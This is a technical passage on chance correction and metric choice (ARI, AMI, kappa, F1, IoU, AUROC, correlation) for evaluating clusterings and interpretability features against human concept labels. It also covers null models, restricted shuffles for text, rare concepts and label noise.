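The shuffling behind the ARI and AMI preserves the size of every group. Statisticians call it the permutation model. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, compare it with two alternatives. One preserves only the number of clusters and gives every clustering with that number the same probability. The other gives the same probability to every possible clustering of the items, from one big group to all singletons. Gates and Ahn also distinguish two-sided comparisons, which randomize both partitions, from one-sided comparisons, which randomize the clustering but leave the human categories as they are. (Under the permutation model this makes no difference.)

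For the Rand index, the null model matters only through the probability $r$ that two items picked at random share a group. With $r_K$ for the clustering and $r_C$ for the categories,

$$E[\text{Rand}] = r_K\,r_C + (1-r_K)(1-r_C)$$

Applied to the twelve words, with their raw Rand index of 0.76, this gives:

| Null model | $r_K$ | $r_C$ | Expected Rand | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
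| Fixed number of clusters, two-sided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| All clusterings, two-sided | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| All clusterings, one-sided | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Fixing only the number of clusters changes almost nothing here, because splitting twelve words at random into three clusters puts about as many pairs together as clusters of 6, 4 and 2 do. Allowing all clusterings lowers the ARI from 0.45 to 0.10, although the clustering itself is the same. There are about 4.2 million ways to group twelve words, with between five and six groups on average, so most pairs of words are in different groups in most of them. Two such groupings chosen at random agree on 73% of pairs on average, and the clustering's 76% is only slightly higher.

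The null model can also change how pairs of clusterings rank by similarity. Gates and Ahn compare four groupings of 20 items: W has four equal groups, X is W with one item moved, Y has ten equal groups, and Z has ten groups of unequal size. W and X are the most similar pair under every version of the Rand index, but the order of the other five pairs varies. Z has a raw Rand index of about 0.76 with each of the others. The permutation model preserves Z's unequal group sizes in every shuffle, which gives Z higher adjusted scores with W and X than with Y. Under the model of all clusterings, any two groupings of 20 items have an expected Rand index of 0.80, so the ranking is the same as for the raw index and Z's adjusted scores are all about −0.2.

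Similar reversals occurred in real data. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, lets the user set the number of clusters but not their sizes. Gates and Ahn ran it 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, and almost every run produced different cluster sizes. The ordinary ARI was consistently higher than a one-sided ARI that fixed only the number of clusters, and most runs changed rank between the two. In 35 studies of gene expression in cancer, seven clusterings were better than chance by the ordinary ARI but worse than chance by the one-sided version, and three showed the reverse. The disagreement occurred even when the ordinary ARI was above 0.4.

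Gates and Ahn recommend choosing a null model that fixes whatever the clustering method fixes, and using a one-sided comparison whenever there is a reference grouping. To compare K-means clusters of a model's representations with a given set of human categories, this means using a one-sided comparison with a fixed number of clusters, which the standard ARI does not do. A weakness of this null is that, with many items, most clusterings with a given number of clusters have groups of nearly equal size, while a real algorithm's groups may be far less even. Gates and Ahn acknowledge that other distributions could be closer to the clusterings found in practice.

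Resampled mutual information implicitly involves a choice of null model, although Lim presents it as an index that needs none and treats dependence on a null model as a reason to avoid adjustment. The index is 0 exactly when the clustering and the categories put pairs together independently of each other, at their observed rates, which is also the reference point of the permutation model.

### Nulls built from the data

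The adjusted index does not always average 0 under the null model. According to Lippitt and colleagues, its mean is guaranteed to be 0 if $E[S]$ and $S_{\max}$ keep their original values when recalculated from any table the null model could generate. The permutation model meets this condition because shuffling preserves the group sizes, and $E[S]$ depends only on them. A null model that draws each item's label independently at the observed frequencies can fail it, because the group sizes vary between draws and $E[S]$ may vary with them. Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that assumes both raters share one set of label frequencies, fails the condition and does not average exactly 0.

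Their two examples of breakdown use toy indices that depend only on the number of items in one group, $u$. One index is $u^2$, whose maximum is the square of the total number of items. If six of twelve words are animals, $u^2$ is 36. A null that makes each word an animal with probability one half gives $u$ an average of 6 and a variance of 3, so the average of $u^2$ is $36 + 3 = 39$. The adjusted score is $(36-39)/(144-39) = -0.03$. The adjusted score can never be positive, because the null's average of $u$ equals the observed count and the variance can't be negative.

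In the other example, the index is $u$, and the score is divided by the standard deviation under the null instead of by the distance to a maximum. The average under the null equals the observed $u$, so the numerator and the score are always 0.

Nobody would use either index to measure agreement, but the same problem could be harder to notice when a researcher builds their own null for model features. For example, they might simulate a random feature by making it fire on each token independently at the real feature's rate, rather than by shuffling the real firings. The error may well be negligible on a large sample. A researcher can check by computing the full adjusted score for simulated random features and seeing whether it averages 0.

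### What a score of 1 means

Changing $S_{\max}$ changes what counts as perfect agreement. Ordinary kappa sets $S_{\max}$ to 1, so it reaches 1 only if the two raters label every item identically. Lippitt and colleagues describe another version, which Cohen also considered, that sets $S_{\max}$ to the highest agreement possible given how often each rater uses each label.

The two versions of kappa can differ widely for a single feature. Suppose beds cover 5% of pixels, and the image unit fires on 0.5% of pixels, all of them inside beds. The unit agrees with the label on 95.5% of pixels, and chance agreement is 94.55%, so ordinary kappa is $0.0095/0.0545 = 0.17$. But a unit that fires so rarely can agree with the label on at most 95.5% of pixels, so the other version of kappa is 1. That score would be misleading for a unit that misses 90% of bed pixels, though reasonable if the question is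 whether the unit fires only on beds.

The choice of maximum can also make a score of 1 impossible. For mutual information under the model of all clusterings, Gates and Ahn use the highest value any clustering of the items could reach, which is $\log_2 N$, or 3.58 bits for twelve words. The categories of the twelve words have an entropy of 1.46 bits, so even a clustering that reproduced them exactly would score at most 0.41.

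### Chance baselines for F1 and IoU

F1 and IoU don't correct for chance agreement, and methods for scoring features often use them without a correction. Karvonen and colleagues' coverage metric averages uncorrected F1 scores, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) pairs each annotated attribute with the SAE feature that has the highest F1.

Suppose a feature fires at random on a share $q$ of inputs, and a concept has prevalence $p$. A share $p$ of the firings will carry the label by luck, so precision is $p$. The feature will fire on a share $q$ of the labelled inputs, so recall is $q$. As *Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (2019) derives for a random classifier, this gives

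$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If the feature fires as often as the concept occurs, its chance F1 is $p$. *MoVa* (2025) uses this as the baseline for classifiers of moral values, where a "liberty" label with a prevalence of 0.19 has a chance F1 of 0.19. If the feature always fires, F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by calling everything positive.

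| The feature fires at random on | F1 at $p=0.5$ | F1 at $p=0.01$ | IoU at $p=0.5$ | IoU at $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| all inputs | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) counts a metric as chance-corrected if random classifiers' scores have a known upper limit that is well below 1 and depends only on the number of classes. F1 on a single label fails this test because its limit also depends on $p$.

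An average of F1 over several concepts therefore mixes different baselines. A feature that is always on has a mean F1 of 0.34 on a list with one concept at $p=0.5$ and one at $p=0.01$. If nine in ten concepts have $p=0.5$ and the rest have $p=0.01$, the same useless feature averages 0.60. So two papers with different concept lists can report quite different averages for equally good dictionaries.

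The order of two dictionaries on the same list can also change. In this example, each feature fires as often as its concept occurs:

| | F1 at $p=0.5$ | F1 at $p=0.01$ | Mean F1 | Mean after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dictionary B | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

B has the higher raw F1, but A has the higher score after correction. Chance alone gives an F1 of 0.5 on the common concept, so each additional point of F1 raises the adjusted score by two points, compared with about one point on the rare concept.

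The corrected F1 in this table is a familiar quantity. If $t$ is the share of inputs that are true positives, putting F1 into the adjustment formula with a maximum of 1 gives

$$\frac{2(t - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

which is Cohen's kappa between the feature's firings and the label. This is the single-feature case of the equivalence that Warrens proved, and it means that nobody needs a new metric to correct F1 for chance.

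The correction hardly matters if every concept is rare, since any random feature has an expected F1 of at most 0.02 for a concept with 1% prevalence. It matters more for common concepts and for features that fire very often. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) finds features that are active on more than half of all tokens in a model related to the SAE. It reports a frequency-adjusted F1 alongside ordinary F1 because firing rates span many orders of magnitude.

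Firing rates also affect comparisons between features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classes a feature as novel if its firings have an IoU below 0.1 with those of a reference SAE's features. The novel features had median firing rates of 0.8 to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for shared features. A null that matched firing rates explained a substantial part of the apparent novelty.

### Is shuffling labels fair to text?

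When $E[S]$ has no convenient formula, researchers can estimate it by shuffling the labels many times and averaging the resulting scores. Shuffling labels freely across tokens assumes that every order is equally likely. But Arabic words, quotations and computer code occur in runs of consecutive tokens, and features that track them also fire in runs.

Sliding the labels along the firings through every position, wrapping around at the end, gives exactly the same average overlap as free shuffling, however long the runs are. In very short texts, chance overlap can be higher if the runs have to stay inside the text, because long runs then have little room to miss each other. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) considers two annotators who mark 9 and 12 of the same 20 tokens, with an F1 of 0.86. The formula above gives a chance F1 of 0.51. If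 each annotator marked three spans, and each span is moved at random as a whole, chance F1 is 0.53. If each marked a single span, chance F1 is 0.65, and the corrected score is 0.60 instead of the 0.69 for three spans. Adding ten unmarked tokens to the three-span text lowers chance F1 to 0.35, and it approaches 0 in long texts with few marks.

The spread of chance scores around their average is a bigger problem. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated on-off series, 300 steps long, in which each series jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 at each step. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for 2x2 tables that assumes independent observations, wrongly found an association in most pairs. By a rough calculation, 300 such steps carry about as much information about an association as 30 independent ones. Harris instead compares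 the real score with the scores after shifting one series in time, which leaves its runs intact. With 19 shifts in each direction, this test gave 10 false alarms in 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 real associations. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this approach as a permutation test that allows only some of the possible permutations.

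For long texts, free shuffling gives a usable $E[S]$, but it makes weak agreement look far more certain than it is. The corrected score also still includes agreement that comes only from recognizing a document's topic. Suppose 10% of documents are code, a label applies to 20% of the tokens in them and to none elsewhere, and a feature fires on a random 20% of the tokens in the same documents. Label and feature each cover 2% of all tokens, so free shuffling gives a chance F1 of 0.02. The actual F1 is 0.20, for a corrected score of 0.18. Shuffling labels only within each document gives a chance F1 of 0.20 and a corrected score of 0. The feature carries information about the label only by distinguishing code from other text. If the label is "variable name", most readers would find the score of 0 more useful, because the feature does not distinguish variable names from other tokens in code.

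In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) restrict the null distribution to rearrangements that preserve the known dependence between observations. They developed this rule for brain-imaging studies with twins and siblings, but it is general. It allows moving whole blocks, or shuffling observations within a block if they are interchangeable. For text, this suggests swapping the label records of whole documents of equal length, or shifting labels within a document.

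Restricting the shuffle can also control for properties other than order. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles category labels only among words of similar length, so length alone cannot produce a high score. In its comparison of encoders, even an untrained network scored higher than all 1,000 length-matched shuffles. This result supports the proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) to also use randomized networks as a null.

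### One comparison at a time

Correction sets the average chance score for a single comparison to 0, but the best of many chance comparisons will still average above 0. A researcher who tried 100 random clusterings of the twelve words and reported only the best would have an even chance of reporting an ARI of 0.45 or more. Selection can also favour one kind of candidate. Romano and colleagues report that some measures tend to favour clusterings with many clusters when used to find the one closest to a reference grouping. One way to correct the best score is to repeat the whole search on every shuffled data set. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the SAE feature that best separated two sets of texts. The feature's difference in activation was 31.55, while the largest difference under shuffled labels averaged 1.43.

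*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses shuffles to calibrate similarity scores for two networks' representations, and finds that much of the apparent convergence between networks disappears on global measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies this method to the best-matching pair of layers. It searches for the best pair again after every shuffle and replaces $E[S]$ in the adjustment formula with a high quantile of the best-pair scores, so an adjusted score of 0 is already better than most of what chance produces.

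## What do rare concepts and unequal categories do to a score?

Correcting for chance gives unrelated records an average score of 0, but it does not make scores for rare and common concepts comparable. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a feature fires on all 100 and on 100 others. The feature has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Both values stay the same if the concept is instead present in 2,500 inputs and the feature fires on all of those and on 2,500 others.

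| Metric | Rare concept (1%) | Common concept (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Rand index | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ARI | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random labelled input activates the feature more strongly than a random unlabelled one, with ties counted as half. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all cut-offs, with each weighted by the recall it adds as the cut-off is lowered. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables. For the Rand index and the ARI, "fires" and "doesn't fire" are two clusters, and "labelled" and "unlabelled" are two categories.

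### Why the scores move

Accuracy is high for the rare concept because 9,800 of the 10,000 inputs lack the label and don't make the feature fire. A feature that never fired would also have an accuracy of 0.99.

AUROC has a similar problem. For a feature that is either on or off, it is the average of recall and the share of unlabelled inputs on which the feature stays off. The 100 false alarms are half of all firings but 1% of the 9,900 unlabelled inputs, so they barely lower the score. With 1,000 false alarms, AUROC would still be 0.95, although 91% of the firings would be wrong. When the concept is common, the 2,500 false alarms are a third of the unlabelled inputs, and AUROC drops to 0.83.

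F1 and IoU don't use the true negatives, so they depend only on precision and recall, which are the same in both cases. The AUPRC of an on-off feature with a recall of 1 equals its precision. But a random feature has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in one case and 0.25 in the other, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is much more impressive for the rare concept. Kappa falls from 0.66 for the rare concept to 0.50 for the common one because it is F1 corrected for chance, and chance F1 rises with prevalence.

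When recall is 1, phi is the square root of the product of precision and the share of unlabelled inputs on which the feature is off. That share falls from 0.99 to 0.67, which lowers phi from 0.70 to 0.58. For rare concepts in general, phi is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, so it behaves much like F1 but uses the geometric mean of precision and recall instead of the harmonic mean.

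The ARI falls furthest because it scores pairs of inputs. A pair counts as an agreement if the feature is right about both inputs or wrong about both. With an accuracy of 0.75, that happens for about $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$ of pairs, which is the Rand index. For a large number of inputs, the corrected score is related to kappa by

$$\text{ARI} \approx \kappa\,\frac{2w + \kappa(1-w)}{1+w}, \qquad w = (1-2p)(1-2q)$$

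where $p$ is the prevalence and $q$ is the share of inputs on which the feature fires. If both are small, $w$ is close to 1 and the ARI is close to kappa. If the feature fires on half of the inputs, $w$ is 0 and the ARI is kappa squared, here $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The square also removes the sign. A feature that fires exactly where the concept is absent has an ARI of 1, because it divides the inputs into the same two groups as the label does. That makes the ARI a poor choice for scoring a single feature.

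### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 existing evaluation methods into one notation and tested how well 18 metrics handle rare concepts and unequal categories. In their framework, a metric is any function of the feature's activations and the concept's labels. An evaluation also includes the source of the labels, the unit of scoring (an image, a pixel or a token) and the dataset. Holding these three fixed makes it possible to compare metrics alone.

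Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests in which they damaged a correct set of labels and checked whether the score fell. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a feature that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this share was above 90% in both tests, both on average over eight sets of real neurons and probes and for simulated features that match their concept perfectly.

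The rare case above is a missing-labels test. A perfect feature fires on 200 inputs, all labelled. Deleting half the labels leaves 100 labelled inputs and 100 apparent false alarms, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and AUROC from 1 to 0.995. If the feature had fired on only 0.1% of inputs, F1 would have fallen just as far, but AUROC would have fallen by 0.00025, which is too little to count.

The paper treats the label as the predictor, so several of its names mean something different when the feature is the detector. The following table translates them. The two test columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell, and the last column gives the result of a ranking test described below.

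| Metric, with the feature as detector | Name in the paper | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| F1 | F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | 0.809 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
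| AUROC with roles swapped | AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.690 |
| AUPRC with roles swapped | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |

As the "pets" example suggests, precision never falls in the extra-labels test, and recall stays the same on average in the missing-labels test. A detector's ordinary AUROC fails the missing-labels test. The quantity that the paper calls AUC fails the extra-labels test instead, so applying the statement "AUC is biased towards generic concepts" to ordinary AUROC would get the direction of the bias wrong.

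AUPRC is even easier to misread because it has two versions. The one that passed, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, uses the label to predict the firing. It would be 0.51 and 0.75 in the two cases at the start of this section, whereas the usual AUPRC is 0.50 in both. Oikarinen and colleagues class the usual version as borderline because it fails for a perfect feature that fires on half of the inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels then labels every input positive, so precision is 1 at any cut-off.

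The five metrics that passed were F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the swapped AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts, and their data support this. Ordinary AUROC passed both tests for every neuron on a dataset of bird photographs in which every concept appears in at least 5% of images. In the missing-labels test on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of images, the AUROC score fell for only 21% of a classifier's output neurons.

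Some of the failures depend on the cut-off of 0.001. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001 for the ImageNet classifier, AUROC's result rose from 21% to 78%. So AUROC usually falls when labels are missing, but the drop is too small to show in scores rounded to two or three decimals.

F1 and IoU also did much worse in one of the eight settings than their averages suggest. In the missing-labels test on the output neurons of a scene classifier, they fell for only 57% of neurons. Expected F1 always falls when labels go missing, but it barely changes if the feature fires on far fewer inputs than carry the label, and random variation can then make the measured F1 rise. The firing threshold may therefore have been too strict for this network. Pearson correlation, which needs no threshold, fell for at least 97% of neurons in every setting.

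Errors in real names are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They call the results essentially identical, and the same metrics did pass, but the percentages changed. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy with the roles swapped went from 0% to 65%, and accuracy went from 46% to 71%.

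Passing is meant as a minimum requirement. Two failing metrics with opposite weaknesses can be combined into one that passes, as precision and recall are in F1. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy computed in both directions also passed, at least in the two settings where Oikarinen and colleagues tried it on real neurons.

### Ranking names for neurons with a known function

In the ranking test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known in advance, such as a classifier's output neuron for "goldfish". They scored every neuron against every concept on a list and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored above every incorrect pair, and random scores would give about 0. Pearson correlation had the highest average over ten settings (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), the swapped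 AUPRC (0.841) and F1 or IoU (0.814).

A poor metric can look excellent if the concept list has no overlapping broad and narrow concepts. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone, nearly every metric scored above 0.99, including precision. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories and a neuron for each, precision fell to 0.08, because a goldfish neuron also has perfect precision for "fish" and "animal". F1 fell only to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. The usual AUPRC fell from 0.9999, the best score of any metric, to 0.11, probably because its chance level equals the prevalence, which raises the scores of broad categories.

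Correlation may have beaten F1 because it uses the full range of activations. F1 needs a firing threshold, and Oikarinen and colleagues chose one firing rate per setting, which is unlikely to suit every neuron. They also warn that output neurons may differ from the hidden neurons and SAE features that researchers usually want to name. The test is also about ranking, and a metric can rank names well but still give scores that are hard to compare across concepts, as phi does when it falls from 0.70 to 0.58 in the opening example.

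Cosine similarity is sensitive to a feature's average activation because, unlike Pearson correlation, it does not subtract each list's mean first. In Oikarinen and colleagues' table, adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons lowered cosine's ranking result from 0.90 to 0.04 (their text gives 0.99 and 0.01), and no other metric changed. If a feature has the same positive activation on every input, its cosine similarity with a concept is the square root of the concept's prevalence, so 0.1 for a concept in 1% of inputs and 0.5 for one in 25%. The larger a neuron's average activation is relative to its variation, the more cosine similarity is biased towards common concepts. This matters less for an SAE feature that is exactly zero on most inputs.

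### Top-and-random sampling

Labelling every input is expensive, so researchers often score a feature on a small sample. A uniform sample of 50 inputs would probably contain no example of a concept that appears in 1% of inputs. A common solution is top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the sample from inputs that strongly activate the feature and chooses the other half at random. Researchers at OpenAI used it to score explanations of language-model neurons in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues used it for SAE features.

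Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Pearson correlation passes both label tests on full data, but with this sampling it fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra-labels test. An overly broad label is wrong mainly on inputs where the feature doesn't fire, and only the random half of the sample can contain those. Suppose a perfect feature fires on 1% of inputs and the broader label adds another 1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of the added labels is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. In the other 78% of samples, the correct and broad labels are indistinguishable. The simulation gave a similar result, with the correlation falling in 23% of trials. At a firing rate of 0.1%, it fell in 3%.

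On this sample, correlation therefore measures something close to precision. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues had earlier found fairly low F1 scores for explanations with very high correlations in the OpenAI study.

Oversampling is fine if the score corrects for it. If strongly activating inputs are 50 times as likely to enter the sample as they would be in a uniform draw, each should get a weight of 1/50. This is importance sampling, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied to crowd workers' ratings in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They mostly drew images that either activate the neuron strongly or probably show the concept, as judged by SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run, and then reweighted them. The estimated correlation was about as accurate as with 30 times as many uniformly drawn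 images. Sampling by activation alone also helped, though less.

### One threshold for every concept

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues applied one cut-off to concepts of very different prevalence. They counted each unit as active on its top 0.5% of positions and called it a detector if its IoU with some label exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best example units in the Network Dissection paper reach an IoU of only 30%.

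Part of the reason for such low scores is the limit that the fixed firing rate puts on IoU, which is below 0.3 for any label that covers more than about 1.7% of the pixels. A more serious problem is that an IoU of 0.04 stands for different things. If the label covers a share $p$ of the pixels, the unit passes when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{0.04}{1.04}\left(1 + \frac{p}{0.005}\right)$$

| Share of pixels with the label | Precision needed | Recall this implies |
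|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 81% | 4% |

For a rare label, a unit can pass even if 95% of its firings are elsewhere. For a common one it has to be nearly pure. (Measured against chance, the order is different: a precision of 4% is 85 times the chance level for the rarest label in the table, while 81% is only 8 times the chance level for the commonest.)

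This affects comparisons between types of concept. Bau and colleagues labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of pixels on average, and a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels needs a precision of about 74% to count as a detector of an average colour. They computed IoU for each type of concept only on images that have labels of that type. If each texture image carries one of the 47 texture labels, an average texture covers about 2% of the relevant pixels, and the same unit needs a precision of 20%. For an average one of the 468 scene labels, it needs about 5%. The threshold may therefore partly explain why a layer has many scene detectors and few colour detectors. Bau and colleagues checked that the order of the networks stays stable at other thresholds, but that check compares networks on the same labels and doesn't test whether the threshold favours some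 types of concept.

### Wrong labels

A small rate of wrong labels can greatly lower the score for a rare concept. Suppose a perfect feature fires on exactly the 100 inputs that show the concept, and raters wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,900. This adds 99 false labels to the 100 true ones, and F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. The feature at the start of this section had the same F1, and half of its firings were wrong. If 2,500 of the 10,000 inputs had shown the concept, the same 1% error rate would have produced 75 false labels and an F1 of 0.99.

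The direction of the error also affects the score. If raters instead overlooked 1% of the inputs that show the rare concept, they would miss one input, and F1 would be 0.995.

Metrics that tolerate false alarms on rare concepts can still be distorted by wrong labels. With 99 false labels, the perfect feature has a recall of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.75, while the flawed feature has an AUROC of 0.995. The perfect feature's precision remains 1 because it doesn't fire on any of the wrongly marked inputs. High precision with a recall of about one half can therefore be a sign of bad labels, so it is worth checking some of the apparent misses before concluding that the feature is flawed.

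Actual error rates can be far above 1%. In the crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong in 13% of ratings, even though the test used concepts as clear as "lizard". At 1% prevalence, one such rater would produce 87 true marks and about 1,290 false ones in 10,000 pictures, and a perfect feature would have an F1 of 0.12. If raters made mistakes independently, a majority vote of three would raise this to 0.29, and a vote of nine to 0.87. Real raters probably tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pictures, so extra votes would probably help less.

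The study's alternative to voting is to apply Bayes' rule, starting from how likely the concept was before anyone looked. If the prior probability is 1% and two raters with an error rate of 13% both say yes, the odds are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 0.45$$

which is a probability of only 31%. A third yes would raise it to 75%. A majority vote would have recorded a certain yes after two.

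Using the same prior for every image worked only about as well as majority voting. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior was much better and reached a similar error at about a fifth of the cost. With 90 images per neuron and two raters, a score cost $0.72, and Oikarinen and colleagues expected it to be off by about 12%.

A drawback is that the score then partly measures agreement with SigLIP. They used the procedure to compare five methods of naming neurons automatically, and the winning method itself learns from SigLIP's labels. It also won with the uniform prior, but for one of the two networks, the second- and third-placed methods swapped places depending on the prior.

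### Large categories and the ARI

When some categories in a partition are much larger than others, the ARI mostly measures agreement on the largest ones, because they contain most of the same-category pairs. Suppose 100 items belong to categories of 10, 10, 10 and 70. The largest category has 70% of the items and 95% of the same-category pairs, but only 27% of the entropy, on which the AMI is based. The ARI's weighting is fixed, whereas a researcher averaging scores over features can choose whether to weight each feature by how often it fires.

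Because of this difference, Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the human categories are large and equal in size, and the AMI when they are unequal and some are small. They argue that Shannon entropy rises steeply when a pure cluster gets its first members from another category. If 2% of a cluster comes from a second category, its entropy is 14% of the maximum for two categories, while the squared measure behind the ARI is at 8%. The AMI therefore rewards complete purity more than the ARI does, which they consider appropriate for small categories, where a few wrong members matter a lot.

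Their example compares two clusterings of 150 items that belong to three categories of 50. The first matches one category exactly but swaps six items each way between the other two, which misplaces 12 items. The second misplaces 10 items, spread across all three categories. The ARI is higher for the second clustering (0.81 versus 0.79), while the AMI is higher for the first (0.77 versus 0.74).

The ARI's ranking seems reasonable here, but the margin is small. If the first clustering swapped five items each way, so that both clusterings misplaced 10, the ARI would also be higher for the clustering with the pure cluster, at 0.82 against 0.81. So when categories are equal in size, the choice between the two indices will often matter little.

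It matters much more with categories of 10, 10, 10 and 70. Consider two clusterings of those 100 items. Clustering A puts the whole large category in its own cluster but mixes the small ones, so each of the other three clusters has four items from one small category and three from each of the other two. Clustering B keeps each small category together but adds 10 items from the large category to the third small category's cluster.

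| | Clustering A | Clustering B |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced items | 18 | 10 |
| ARI | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| AMI | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Normalised clustering accuracy | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Clustering A has an ARI of 0.92 even though it contains almost no information about which small category an item belongs to. That score would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a model distinguishes the small categories. B ranks first by AMI, as the advice of Romano and colleagues implies it should.

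Gagolewski shows that the AMI, like the ARI and NMI, still changes if one category grows while the shares of it that go to each cluster stay the same. His normalised clustering accuracy, in the last row of the table, does not. It matches clusters to categories one to one, takes the share of each category in its matched cluster, and averages these shares with equal weight. It then rescales the average so that spreading every category evenly over the clusters scores 0. For clustering A the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, which average to 0.55, and with four categories this becomes $(0.55-0.25)/0.75 = 0.40$.

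Normalised clustering accuracy also responds more predictably to corrections than the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI). Gagolewski generated 10,000 random tables with categories of 100, 100, 100 and 700 items, where each cluster clearly matched one category, and corrected one misplaced item in each table. Normalised clustering accuracy always rose, but the ARI and the AMI sometimes fell. The disadvantage of normalised clustering accuracy is that it does not correct for chance.

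Weighting every category equally is not always desirable either. In the example, each small category has a tenth of the items but a quarter of the weight in normalised clustering accuracy and almost a quarter of the entropy used to calculate the AMI. If a small category has only ten members and raters mislabelled two of them, those errors lower both scores considerably but barely change the ARI.

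## Do more clusters or more features raise the score by themselves?

For some metrics they do. Putting each of the twelve words in its own cluster gives a purity of 1 and an NMI almost as high as that of the clustering that misplaced only bacon and salmon. Purity and NMI start to climb long before this extreme, as the average scores of random clusterings show:

| Twelve words dealt at random into | Purity | NMI | ARI and AMI |
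|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster of 12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 clusters of 3 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 6 clusters of 2 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 12 clusters of 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0 |

A larger SAE also has an advantage when a researcher matches each concept to its best feature, because more features give more chances of a lucky match. Correcting each score for chance does not remove this advantage.

### Why splitting a cluster cannot lower mutual information

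After a split, anyone who knows a word's new cluster can still work out its old one by merging the two halves again, so the new clusters can't reveal less about its category. If $K'$ is the clustering $K$ after a split,

$$I(K';C) = I(K;C) + I(K';C\mid K)$$

where the last term is the information that the split adds within the old clusters. It is never negative.

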